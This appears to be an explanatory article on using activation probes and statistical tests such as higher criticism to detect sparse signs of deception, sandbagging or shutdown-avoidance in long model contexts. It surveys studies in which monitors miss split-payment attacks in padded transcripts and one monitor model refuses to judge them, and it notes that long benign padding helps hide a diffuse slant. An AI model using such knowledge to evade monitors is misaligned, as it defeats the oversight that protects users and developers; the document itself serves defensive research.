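# Detecting sparse, faint signs of misaligned reasoning in long model contexts

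## The detection problem and what the monitor sees

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AI developers can attach a small classifier, called a probe, to a model's internal workings to score each token for a concerning concept, such as an intent to deceive. Detecting sparse, faint signs of misaligned reasoning means turning those scores into one decision about a whole session when very few tokens carry the concept and each carries it weakly. A session may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so even a good probe produces many high scores by chance, mixed in with the few that matter. Statisticians faced a similar problem in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes, of which a few differ slightly between two groups of patients. Much of what they worked out also applies to token scores.

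### Tokens, activations and scores

The *context* is all the text a model has read and written in one session, and N is its length in tokens. At each token the model computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, which determine what it writes next. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these activations that is used to detect a concept. To build one, researchers collect activations from passages with and without the concept, then fit the weights so that the sum is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Some developers therefore screen all traffic with probes and send only the flagged cases to a language-model classifier, which needs far more computation. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026* describes this arrangement.

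Raw probe outputs have no natural unit, so they are standardized against benign tokens. The *token score* is the raw output minus the mean output for benign tokens, divided by the standard deviation of those benign outputs. Benign tokens therefore have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a score of 2.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the benign mean.

Misaligned reasoning here means reasoning in which the model pursues an aim that its developers and users did not give it and would not accept, or works out how to conceal such an aim. Examples include planning to deceive the user, deciding to do badly on a test on purpose (*sandbagging*), and looking for a way to avoid being shut down. A model can reason like this without acting on it, so the concept is wider than misbehaviour in its actions. In practice, the concept covers whatever the people who labelled the probe's training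 data counted as an instance, which limits what any score can mean. A *signal token* is a token at which the concept is present and the score shifts upwards.

The remaining terms come from hypothesis testing. The *null* is the hypothesis that the context contains no signal token. A token's *p-value* is the probability, under the null, of a score at least as high as the one the probe gave it. If benign scores follow the standard normal curve, a score of 2.5 has a p-value of about 0.006, and a score of 5 has a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. A *false positive* is a benign context that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign contexts that it flags. *Power* is the probability that the monitor flags a context that does contain signal tokens.

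The false positive rate and power are both measured here per context, not per token. If one benign token in a hundred exceeds a cut-off, a benign context of 100,000 tokens will have about 1,000 tokens above it. A monitor that raised an alarm at any one of them would flag practically every context of that length. The monitor needs a better formula, called a *pooling rule*, for turning N token scores into one score for the context.

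### How much a token score can tell

The broadest evidence that the scores carry information comes from *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, ICML 2026). The paper breaks misaligned behaviour down into 18 "misalignment indicators", small cognitive processes that can occur in several kinds of bad behaviour, and trains linear probes to detect them. The training data were multi-turn conversations written by an automated pipeline. The test data came from different sources: behaviour that an automated system had elicited from models, established misalignment benchmarks, and natural benign conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on these out-of-distribution benchmarks, matching a strong language model acting as judge, and had a low false positive rate on benign traffic.

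AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of true cases a classifier catches against the share of benign cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

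A high AUROC can still leave a sparse signal well hidden. Take a probe that achieved 0.935 on single tokens, with normal scores of standard deviation 1 for signal and benign tokens alike. The difference between a signal score and a benign score then has mean τ, where τ is the upward shift of the signal tokens, and standard deviation √2, so that

AUROC = Φ(τ/√2),

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.935 corresponds to a shift of about 2.1. In a benign context of 100,000 tokens, some 1,600 tokens would score above 2.1 by chance. If a misaligned context held 20 signal tokens, about ten of them would join that crowd. An AUROC for conversations, or for answers, does not even fix the shift at a single token, since a conversation offers many tokens from which to gather evidence.

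Other studies support this on narrower tasks. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested linear probes on models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to "defect". The probes predicted defection with an AUROC above 99%, although the researchers had built them from generic question-and-answer pairs about doing something dangerous, with no information about the trigger or the behaviour. However, models with a planted back door may be unusually easy to read, so this result is not good evidence that probes would do as well on a model whose misalignment arose by accident.

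Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared probes with monitors that read text. They gave harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and tried to predict whether the answer would refuse or comply. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each sentence of the reasoning. On one benchmark it reached an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, of 69 out of 100. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the same reasoning as text, reached 52. On a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe, trained on only 100 examples, beat both the full GPT-4.1 and human annotators. The text was sometimes misleading. In one case a model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions. The language models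 in that comparison are now old, and a current one might do better with the text. The probe could also predict from the first 20 sentences of reasoning how an answer would turn out after up to 50 more.

A probe may also respond to the wrong thing. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether three kinds of internal readout warned of a harmful action before the model took it. They used three model families, one of them in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, and got negative results for all three readouts. If probes do respond to the situation rather than the action, a high score could come from a context that is merely about deception, such as one where the model is helping edit a crime novel. Better pooling could not fix this, because the token scores it combines would already be measuring the wrong thing.

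### Why long contexts and hidden reasoning matter now

The obvious alternative to a probe is to have another language model read the transcript, which works well for ordinary purposes. This method depends on the reasoning appearing in the transcript and the reader model noticing it, and both are becoming less likely.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models open to monitoring are weakening, including the need to reason visibly to solve hard problems. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems of about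 6 minutes. Some experimental models reason in vectors that they never turn into words, so a monitor has only their activations to examine. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) reports that in one such model, the size of GPT-2, separate logistic-regression probes for each position in the hidden reasoning showed that the signal of misalignment was concentrated in the early positions. This suggests that signal tokens need not be spread evenly.

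In tests from May 2026, Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of benign activity came first. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that monitors did poorly at much shorter lengths. They took transcripts of an agent making bank transfers, padded them with irrelevant email and file searches until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens, and asked models from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families to rate each transcript's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated benign transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones. Above 50,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave malicious and benign transcripts nearly the same average rating.

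One of their attacks comes close to the sparse problem. The agent makes three transfers of $3,100, separated by harmless messages, instead of a single prohibited transfer of $9,500, so no one step looks alarming and the evidence lies in the combination. Sonnet 4.5's discrimination fell especially sharply on this attack and on payments to a slightly misspelt address. Part of the difficulty with split payments was that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge between 80% and 100% of those transcripts, depending on length, because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money. The models are several generations old, and Yang and colleagues used a single domain with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position, so their numbers are a poor guide to how often a current monitor fails. But they do show that a monitor can lose the ability to combine scattered evidence well before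 its context window is full.

A probe applies the same weights at every token, however long the context is, so it does not have to track 800,000 tokens at once. Longer contexts still make detection harder, because each additional benign token is another chance for a high score.

### The sparse mixture model

The formal version of the problem comes from Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. They had genes and similar measurements in mind, but nothing in the mathematics depends on that. Write X₁, …, X_N for the N token scores. Under the null, every score is an independent draw from the same normal curve:

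H₀: Xᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1), for i = 1, …, N.

Under the alternative, a small fraction ε of the scores comes from a curve of the same width centred at τ:

H₁: Xᵢ ~ (1 − ε) · Normal(0, 1) + ε · Normal(τ, 1), for i = 1, …, N.

The monitor receives only the scores. The locations of the signal tokens, the signal fraction ε and the signal strength τ are all unknown. The monitor has to decide between H₀ and H₁ for the context as a whole, which is easier than identifying the signal tokens. Donoho and Jin focus mainly on what they call the rare/weak setting, where ε is small, the signals are scattered irregularly, and τ is only 2 or 3 standard deviations, so a single signal does not stand out given the number of scores examined.

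The model is an idealisation, and three of its assumptions matter a great deal for token scores:

- *A known null.* The model takes the distribution of benign scores as given, down to its far tail. For a real probe somebody has to estimate it from benign text, and benign text varies from one kind of task to another.
- *Independent tokens.* Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of the text that produced their activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.
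- *One common shift.* Every signal token moves up by the same τ. Real ones would differ, with some plain and others barely above the noise.

It is still the right place to start, because we can work out exactly what any test can achieve and then relax the assumptions one at a time.

### Three contexts of 100,000 tokens

Three invented contexts, each 100,000 tokens long, illustrate the problem. They differ in how many signal tokens they contain and how far those tokens' scores shift.

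| Case | Signal tokens (m) | Signal fraction (ε) | Signal strength (τ) | AUROC for single tokens | Benign tokens expected above τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.00003 | 5 | 0.9998 | 0.03 |
| B | 150 | 0.0015 | 2.5 | 0.96 | about 620 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.64 | about 30,200 |

In case A, the model has three brief lapses in an otherwise clean session, and the probe reacts strongly to each. In case B, a concerning thought keeps returning, and the probe detects it moderately well. Someone who read every token scoring above 2.5 would read nearly 700, including about 75 signal tokens. In case C, the signal is a slight slant over one token in fifty, and the probe barely distinguishes signal tokens from benign ones. Of the roughly 31,000 tokens that score above 0.5, only about 3% are signal tokens, compared with 2% in the whole context.

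Each case has a fixed number of signal tokens, whereas in the mixture model each token is a signal token with probability ε, so the number varies between contexts. This difference is negligible for B and C but matters for A. With an average of three signal tokens, about one context in twenty would contain none by chance, and no test could detect a signal in those contexts.

Whoever sets up a monitor has to choose its pooling rule and alarm threshold without knowing which of these contexts, if any, will turn up.

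## Turning token scores into p-values

A token score of 4 is alarming only if benign tokens rarely reach 4. A token's p-value measures this as the fraction of benign tokens that score at least as high. Benign p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any probe, so a monitor can count the small ones and compare the count with the number expected by chance. Tests for sparse signals depend heavily on the smallest p-values in a context, which are estimated from the far upper tail of the benign scores, where a developer has the least data.

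*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, illustrates how much detection can depend on that tail. Its probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions at a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, but only 18.9% at a threshold that 1% exceeded. If both groups' scores had been normally distributed with equal spread and the same AUROC, it would have caught about 79% and 71%. The comparison is loose, because the false positives are per turn and the detections per session, but it suggests that the normal curve describes the tail poorly even when a probe separates the two groups well.

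### Ranking each token against benign ones

The safest way to get a p-value makes no assumption about the shape of the curve:

1. Collect benign contexts that played no part in training the probe. Training pushes scores down on its own benign passages, so reusing them would make new benign text look suspicious.
2. Run them through the monitored model and record the probe's output at every token. Some monitors replay one model's text through another, as *AgentDecept* did with Gemini sessions and GLM-4.7-Flash. The benign text then needs the same replay.
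3. Standardise these outputs and sort the resulting n benign scores.
4. Standardise each new token with the same mean and standard deviation, and count the benign scores at least as high.

The p-value of the new token is then

p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 benign scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. Statisticians call this a *conformal p-value*. Standardising the scores in step 3 does not affect it, because their ranking stays the same, but the sum test and the curve-fitting methods below need standardised scores.

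The formula rests on *exchangeability*, which means that if the new token is benign, its score and the n benign scores are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so (barring ties) the chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is exactly 0.005. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new token itself and keeps the p-value from reaching zero. Exchangeability fails when the new text differs in kind from the benign sample or when the probe changes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of training prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed, so benign scores from one deception probe should not be used to calculate p-values for another.

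Even under exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average over possible benign samples, and a developer has just one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) worked out how large the error from a single sample can be. The true rate of benign p-values below a cut-off α varies from sample to sample, with a relative error of roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of benign points. With 1,600 benign points and a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate can exceed 1.5%.

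### How many benign tokens are enough

With n benign scores, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Suppose a developer has 10,000 benign scores and a new context has 100,000 tokens. About ten benign tokens in that context will exceed every score in the sample by chance, and each will get a p-value of 0.0001. A signal token at 8 standard deviations gets the same p-value. The three strong signal tokens of case A would raise the number of such p-values from about ten to about thirteen, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

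Tests on N tokens use p-values near 1/N, the level that about one benign token reaches by chance. By the formula above, the estimated rate at that level is uncertain by about 100% with n = N benign scores and by 10% with n = 100N. For contexts of 100,000 tokens, the larger sample is ten million benign scores. Donoho and Jin often recommend a version of higher criticism, a test based on counts of small p-values, that ignores p-values below 1/N. The developer then doesn't have to resolve p-values that small, but those just above 1/N must still be accurate.

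A small benign sample also causes errors outside the extreme tail. Every token in the context is ranked against the same benign scores, so if those scores happen to be low, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues showed that any two benign p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of benign scores. Even this small correlation matters because a context contains billions of pairs. They applied Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. With three times as many test points as benign ones, the true rate was 20.5%, and for one benign sample in ten it was above 71.7%. By their formula, the rate is about 12% with equal numbers of benign and test points, and 5.1% with 100 times as many benign points as test points.

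They also offer a correction that raises each p-value enough to make the whole set trustworthy for, say, 90% of possible benign samples. It raises the smallest p-value from about 1/n to about 4.6/n, so a developer needs nearly five times as much data for the same resolution.

These figures assume that benign tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are far from independent. The standard adjustment from survey statistics divides the number of tokens by 1 + (L − 1)ρ to get the effective sample size, where L is the number of tokens from each document and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document. If ρ is 0.01, an invented but modest value, ten million tokens from 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each have an effective sample size of about 99,000. Ten million tokens drawn as 100 from each of 100,000 documents have an effective sample size of about five million.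 A developer is therefore better off sampling a few tokens from each of many documents than scoring a few long documents in full.

### Assuming or fitting the tail

Reading p-values off the normal curve would avoid this counting, but the resulting error depends on how heavy the real tail is. Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is a bell curve with heavier tails. It can be built by mixing normal curves of different widths, much as benign text mixes subjects where a probe's scores vary little with subjects where they vary widely. Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, it is hard to tell from a normal curve in the middle, and 2.5% of scores exceed 2, compared with 2.3% for the normal. The two distributions diverge further into the tail.

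| Cut-off | Normal: benign tokens above it in 100,000 | Rescaled t (5 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | about 2,470 |
| 4.26 | 1 | about 136 |
| 5 | 0.03 | about 66 |

In case A, the signal tokens' scores centre on 5. Under a normal null, almost no benign tokens would score that high, but under the heavier-tailed null, 66 would. A p-value of 1 in 100,000 under the heavier-tailed null requires a score of about 12.

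Probe scores may not follow this particular curve, but heavy tails are common in comparable data. Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, attribute them to unmeasured influences and warn that small errors in a fitted centre or width can badly distort the results. A proteomics study, *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023), compared several fitted normal nulls with ranking against *negative controls*, measurements known to contain no effect. On the same data, one fitted curve led to 102 discoveries and another to 240. Only ranking and one normal curve fitted to the controls gave p-values that were nearly uniform over most of their range, and that curve still matched the controls poorly.

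A compromise is to rank tokens in the body of the distribution and fit a curve only to the tail. The developer picks a high cut-off u, takes the k benign scores above it, and fits a *generalised Pareto* curve, which extreme-value theory recommends for the excess over a high cut-off:

P(score > s) ≈ (k/n) · (1 + ξ(s − u)/b)^(−1/ξ).

Here b sets the spread of the excesses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches 0, the tail falls off exponentially, and for the t distribution above, ξ is 0.2. The fit gives p-values below 1/(n + 1), but the extrapolation may be wrong. Suppose 1% of benign scores exceed 2.6 and b is 0.7. A score of 6 then has a p-value of 8 in 100,000 if ξ is 0, and 34 in 100,000 if ξ is 0.2. With 1,000 independent excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.04, small enough to distinguish these two values of ξ. With 100, it is about 0.12, too large to distinguish them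 reliably. One can check the fit by counting how many tokens in fresh benign documents exceed the fitted cut-offs.

### Learning the null from the context itself

If the benign sample does not quite match the context, a developer can try to estimate the null distribution from the context's own scores. Bradley Efron proposed this for gene studies and called it the *empirical null*. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes the method, which assumes that most scores near zero are null, fits a normal curve to the central peak of the histogram, and measures every score against that curve's centre and width.

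The choice of null can reverse a study's conclusion. In data on two kinds of hereditary breast cancer, the standard normal null gave 107 genes that differed between the groups, and the empirical null gave none. In an HIV study, switching to the empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180, because the central peak was narrower than theory predicted. Correlation alone can cause such mismatches. Even if each null score individually follows the standard normal curve, correlated scores can form a histogram that is too wide or too narrow. A width of 1.10 instead of 1 more than doubles the number of null scores beyond 3 standard deviations. Tokens in one context share a subject and a style, so their scores could easily show the same mismatch.

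Donoho and Jin used a simpler version in their gene examples, subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by their standard deviation before applying higher criticism. This works for a sparse signal. In case B, 23 benign tokens are expected to score above 3.5 under a normal null, and the signal adds about 24. Re-standardising the context on its own scores reduces this excess to about 21.

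Subtracting the context's own mean destroys the evidence in case C, where 2% of tokens shift by 0.5 and move the average of the whole context by 0.01. Over 100,000 independent tokens, the average has a standard error of 0.0032, so the shift is 3.2 standard errors and a sum test has a fair chance of detecting it. Subtracting the mean treats this shift as part of the background and sets it to zero. The histogram is still wider by about one standard error and slightly skewed, but the skew is too small to measure.

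Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, proved that a method that learns a normal null from the same data can match one that knows the null, if there are far fewer than N/log N signals. For 100,000 tokens that limit is about 8,700, and case C has only 2,000 signal tokens. But their result is for listing individual signals with few false entries, which an error of 0.01 in the null's centre hardly affects. When the task is to decide whether the context contains any signal, a shift of that size is the only evidence in case C. They also note that when signals only raise scores, as they do here, the null can be estimated from the lower half of the histogram. This protects a moderately strong signal like case B better than case C, where 31% of signal tokens score below zero.

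Taking the centre from other benign contexts keeps the evidence in case C, but only if those contexts have similar averages. If an ordinary change of subject moves a context's average by 0.05, a slant of 0.01 is undetectable with either choice of centre.

### Which benign text to use

Text that is merely about deception, such as a novel about betrayal or a paper on AI safety, may score highly too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B by having the model say false things harmlessly, through sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor reciting a line. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these responses, but under 36% when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other 4%. Gupta and colleagues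 caution that other probes may behave differently. Still, a null built from ordinary assistant conversations would have given an actor's honest rehearsal very small p-values. Those p-values would have been correct, because the text was unlike the benign sample.

Adding material such as fiction about deceit to the benign sample only partly helps, because the pooled null predicts too few high scores for the fiction and too many for ordinary text. Suppose 0.135% of tokens in ordinary text score above 3, 5% do in the fiction, and the fiction makes up 1% of the sample. The pooled null then predicts 184 tokens above 3 in a context of 100,000. An innocent novel about deceit has about 5,000, so it still triggers a false alarm. An ordinary context has only 135, so it could contain about 50 signal tokens without exceeding the predicted count.

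The mismatch can be unrelated to the concept. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, set thresholds to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then translated safe conversations into Swahili. A trained safety classifier flagged none of the translations. When they combined it with a detector that measures how unusual a model's activations are, the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of misaligned conversations caught, but 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%.

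Developers can find such gaps by measuring false positives separately for each kind of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured them this way for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It used separate benign sets for general short prompts, harmless requests that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations and long contexts, and chose thresholds on a different distribution from the test data.

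The next step is to give each kind of token its own null distribution, which helps when the mix of tokens changes from one context to the next. If every context has the same mix as the benign sample, a pooled null works for counting high scores because, as Efron points out for his own method, the count needs only the average null to be right.

| Null | What it corrects | Cost in calibration data |
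|---|---|---|
| One for all tokens | Only the overall level and shape | About 100N tokens, spread over many documents |
| By domain | Subjects on which benign scores run high | The full amount again for each domain; rare domains may lack enough documents |
| By speaker (user, model, tool) | Differences between text the model reads and text it writes | Moderate: most transcripts contain every speaker |
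| By token type | Punctuation, numbers or code symbols with odd scores | Moderate for a few broad types; prohibitive for each vocabulary entry |
| By position | Drift in scores as the context grows | High: only long benign contexts reach late positions |

Splitting tokens by five domains, three speakers, four token types and five position bands makes 300 groups. Ten million benign tokens would leave about 33,000 in each, too few to resolve a p-value of 1 in 100,000. A design that needs less data estimates only a mean and a standard deviation for each group, then pools the standardised scores to estimate one shared tail. It assumes that the groups' score distributions differ in level and width but not in shape. Its accuracy is also limited, because with 10,000 independent tokens in a group, the group's mean is uncertain by 0.01 standard deviations, as much as the whole shift in case C.

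Conditioning on domain also reduces power. If text labelled as fiction is tested against a more lenient null, so is misaligned reasoning that takes place inside a story.

### Tests that need no known null

A developer with no suitable benign text can still test a context if benign scores are symmetric about zero. A benign score of +4 is then exactly as likely as one of −4, however heavy the tails. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) uses this symmetry. Its method sorts the tokens by absolute score, from largest to smallest, and examines the sequence of signs. Under the null, with independent tokens, each sign is a fair coin flip. Signals that raise token scores put more pluses near the top than expected under the null.

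Their main test, the *CUSUM sign test*, adds up the first k signs, each +1 or −1, to get S_k, and takes the largest value of S_k/√k over all k. Dividing by √k makes the variance the same for every k under the null. They proved that, for normally distributed scores and in the limit of long contexts, this test succeeds wherever any test can. A simpler *tail-run test* counts the pluses before the first minus. A run of at least ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ) under the null. In theory, it matches the CUSUM test only when signals are very sparse, but in their simulations of that case it did better.

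At realistic lengths, not knowing the null greatly reduces statistical power. In case A, the three signal tokens would probably head the list, but three pluses in a row happen by chance one time in eight. Recognizing these tokens as unusual requires knowing that benign scores hardly ever reach 5. In case B, about 47 tokens score above 3.5 and 23 below −3.5, which gives S_k/√k of roughly 2.8. With a known null, the same excess over an expected 23 is 4.9 standard deviations.

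A probe's scores on benign text are also unlikely to be symmetric. Training makes the scores rise when the concept is present, so benign text that touches on the concept will produce high scores with no matching low ones. In the sign test, that skew would look like a signal. The test also needs the correct centre of symmetry, and re-centring a context on its own median would hide a dense signal, much as the empirical null does. A developer could check both conditions on benign text from the same source, but the scores from that text would already be enough to compute p-values by rank.

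## How rare and how faint a signal can be and still be found

Whether any test can find a signal depends on how many signal tokens the context holds and how far their scores shift. Statisticians have worked out this trade-off exactly for independent normal scores with a known null distribution. It forms a curve, called the *detection boundary*, on a plot of signal rarity against strength. When contexts are long enough, at least one test is almost always right for signals above the curve, but no test does better than guessing for signals below it.

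### Rarity and strength relative to length

A token that scores 3 stands out among 100 tokens and disappears among a million, so the theory measures both quantities against N:

ε = N^(−β) and τ = √(2r log N), where log is the natural logarithm.

The exponent β measures how rare the signal is. A context of N tokens contains m = N^(1−β) signal tokens, so every token carries the signal at β = 0 and only one does at β = 1. At β = 1/2 there are √N signal tokens, or about 316 in a context of 100,000 tokens. The number r measures how strong the signal is. When N is large, the highest of N benign scores is close to √(2 log N), so at r = 1 a typical signal token scores about as high as the highest-scoring benign token.

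Most other scalings make the question trivial. If β is above 1/2, a signal of any fixed strength τ eventually becomes undetectable as N grows. If τ grows faster than √(log N), the highest score is enough to reveal the signal. With the scaling above, the problem stays hard but possible, and the answer in the limit depends only on β and r.

The boundary is

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

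The Russian mathematician Yuri Ingster found it in the late 1990s. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, put it in this form and proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it without knowing β or r. Translating back into numbers of tokens gives the faintest detectable shift:

τ = √(log(N/m²)), for m between N^(1/4) and N^(1/2),

τ = √(2 log N) − √(2 log m), for m below N^(1/4).

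At 100,000 tokens, N^(1/4) is about 18.

These results hold for the mixture model. *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise* (Hall and Jin, 2010) gives the same boundary for exactly m signal tokens at random positions, and shows that correlation between scores moves the boundary. Below the boundary, the false positive rate and the miss rate of any test add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than guessing at random.

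### Where the boundary comes from

The formula follows from counting the scores above a cut-off and checking whether there are more than expected by chance. We write the cut-off as √(2q log N), where q sets how far out it is. The steps below ignore factors that grow only like powers of log N.

1. A benign token exceeds the cut-off with probability N^(−q). The expected benign count is therefore N^(1−q), and it fluctuates by about its square root, N^((1−q)/2).
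2. A signal token starts from τ, so it has less far to go. For q above r, it exceeds the cut-off with probability N^(−(√q−√r)²).
3. There are N^(1−β) signal tokens, so together they add N^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) to the count.
4. Dividing the addition by the fluctuation gives an excess of N^E standard deviations, where E = (1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

If E is positive, the excess grows without limit as contexts get longer, and the count reveals the signal. The best cut-off maximizes E. Setting the derivative of E with respect to √q to zero gives √q = 2√r, or q = 4r. At that cut-off, E = r − (β − 1/2), which is positive when r exceeds β − 1/2, so the first piece of the boundary is r = β − 1/2.

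When r is above 1/4, the cut-off q = 4r would lie beyond √(2 log N), where benign scores hardly ever reach. A cut-off that high would lose signal tokens without removing any more noise, so the best choice is q = 1. Then E = 1 − β − (1 − √r)², which is positive when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))². This is the second piece, and it meets the first at β = 3/4 and r = 1/4. In the second piece, the highest score alone is enough to detect the signal.

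Donoho and Jin found one consequence surprising. Signal tokens are most numerous around τ, but q = 4r corresponds to a score of 2τ. Moving the cut-off outwards loses signal tokens, but it loses benign tokens much faster. Case B, with 150 signal tokens at τ = 2.5, behaves this way:

| Cut-off | Benign tokens expected above | Signal tokens expected above | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
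| 2.5 | 620 | 75 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 135 | 46 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 23 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 4.5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

In the last row, the expected benign count is below one, so standard deviations are no longer a good guide to how surprising a count is.

### Why no test can do better

Counting scores is a crude method, and a cleverer one might be expected to find fainter signals. The best possible method is the *likelihood-ratio test*. For each token, it works out how much more probable the score is under the mixture than under the null:

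1 − ε + ε · exp(τXᵢ − τ²/2).

The likelihood-ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the tokens and flags the context if the product is large. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate has greater power, so if this test fails below the detection boundary, every other test does too.

*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) shows that detection fails when the *Hellinger distance* between the benign and mixture distributions is too small. The square of this distance is H² = ∫(√f − √g)², where f is the density of a benign token's score and g is the density of the mixture of benign and signal scores. If H² for a single token shrinks faster than 1/N, a context of N tokens looks almost the same with or without the signal. Contexts with and without the signal become completely distinguishable when H² shrinks more slowly than 1/N.

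Below the boundary, scores near the cut-off √(2q log N) contribute about N^(2E) to N·H². This contribution is the square of the excess in a count at that cut-off. When E is negative at every cut-off, N·H² tends to zero. The likelihood-ratio test combines evidence from all score levels, while a count uses only one, but in the limit this gains at most factors of log N.

A monitor could not run this test as it stands, because the test requires the true values of ε and τ. Just above the boundary, a test can show that signal tokens are present but not which tokens they are.

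### When signal tokens are common

If more than √N tokens carry the signal, β is below 1/2 and much smaller shifts are detectable. The signal tokens raise the sum of all the scores by mτ, while chance moves that sum by about √N. A shift of around √N/m is therefore detectable, and this threshold shrinks as N grows with β fixed. Statisticians write τ = N^(−s) for this *dense* regime, and the signal is detectable when s is below 1/2 − β. With 2,000 signal tokens in 100,000, the boundary is at about τ = 0.16.

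The direction of the shift also matters in the dense regime. Cai and Wu compare signals that always raise a score with signals that are equally likely to raise or lower it. When β is above 1/2, both have the same detection boundary. When β is below 1/2, the increases and decreases cancel in the sum and leave only a slightly wider spread of scores, so s must be below (1/2 − β)/2 for the signal to be detectable. For 2,000 signal tokens, this raises the faintest detectable shift from 0.16 to 0.40. A probe that reacts in the wrong direction on some kinds of text would therefore harm detection of diffuse signals most.

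All three of the invented contexts lie above their boundaries:

| Case | Signal tokens | β | Actual τ | Boundary τ at 100,000 tokens | Boundary τ at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.90 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| B | 150 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The last column keeps the number of signal tokens the same and adds 900,000 benign ones. The padding barely affects case A, because the highest benign score rises very slowly with N. It makes case C much harder to detect, putting it exactly on the boundary. A long, innocuous session would therefore do more to help a model hide a diffuse slant than to help it hide a few blatant lapses.

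### The limit and real context lengths

The boundary describes the limit as N goes to infinity, and 100,000 tokens is far from that limit. In case A, about one benign token will score above 4.26. If the shift is reduced to the boundary value of 3.3, the three signal tokens will add an average of half a token above that level, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Case B with τ reduced from 2.5 to 2 is a more telling example, since it still lies well above the boundary of 1.2. At a false positive rate of 1%, direct calculation under the normal model gives these results:

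| Test | Share of such contexts flagged |
|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 8% |
| Highest score | 11% |
| Count above 3.25, with the cut-off chosen in advance | a little over a third |
| Likelihood ratio, given the true ε and τ | about 70% |

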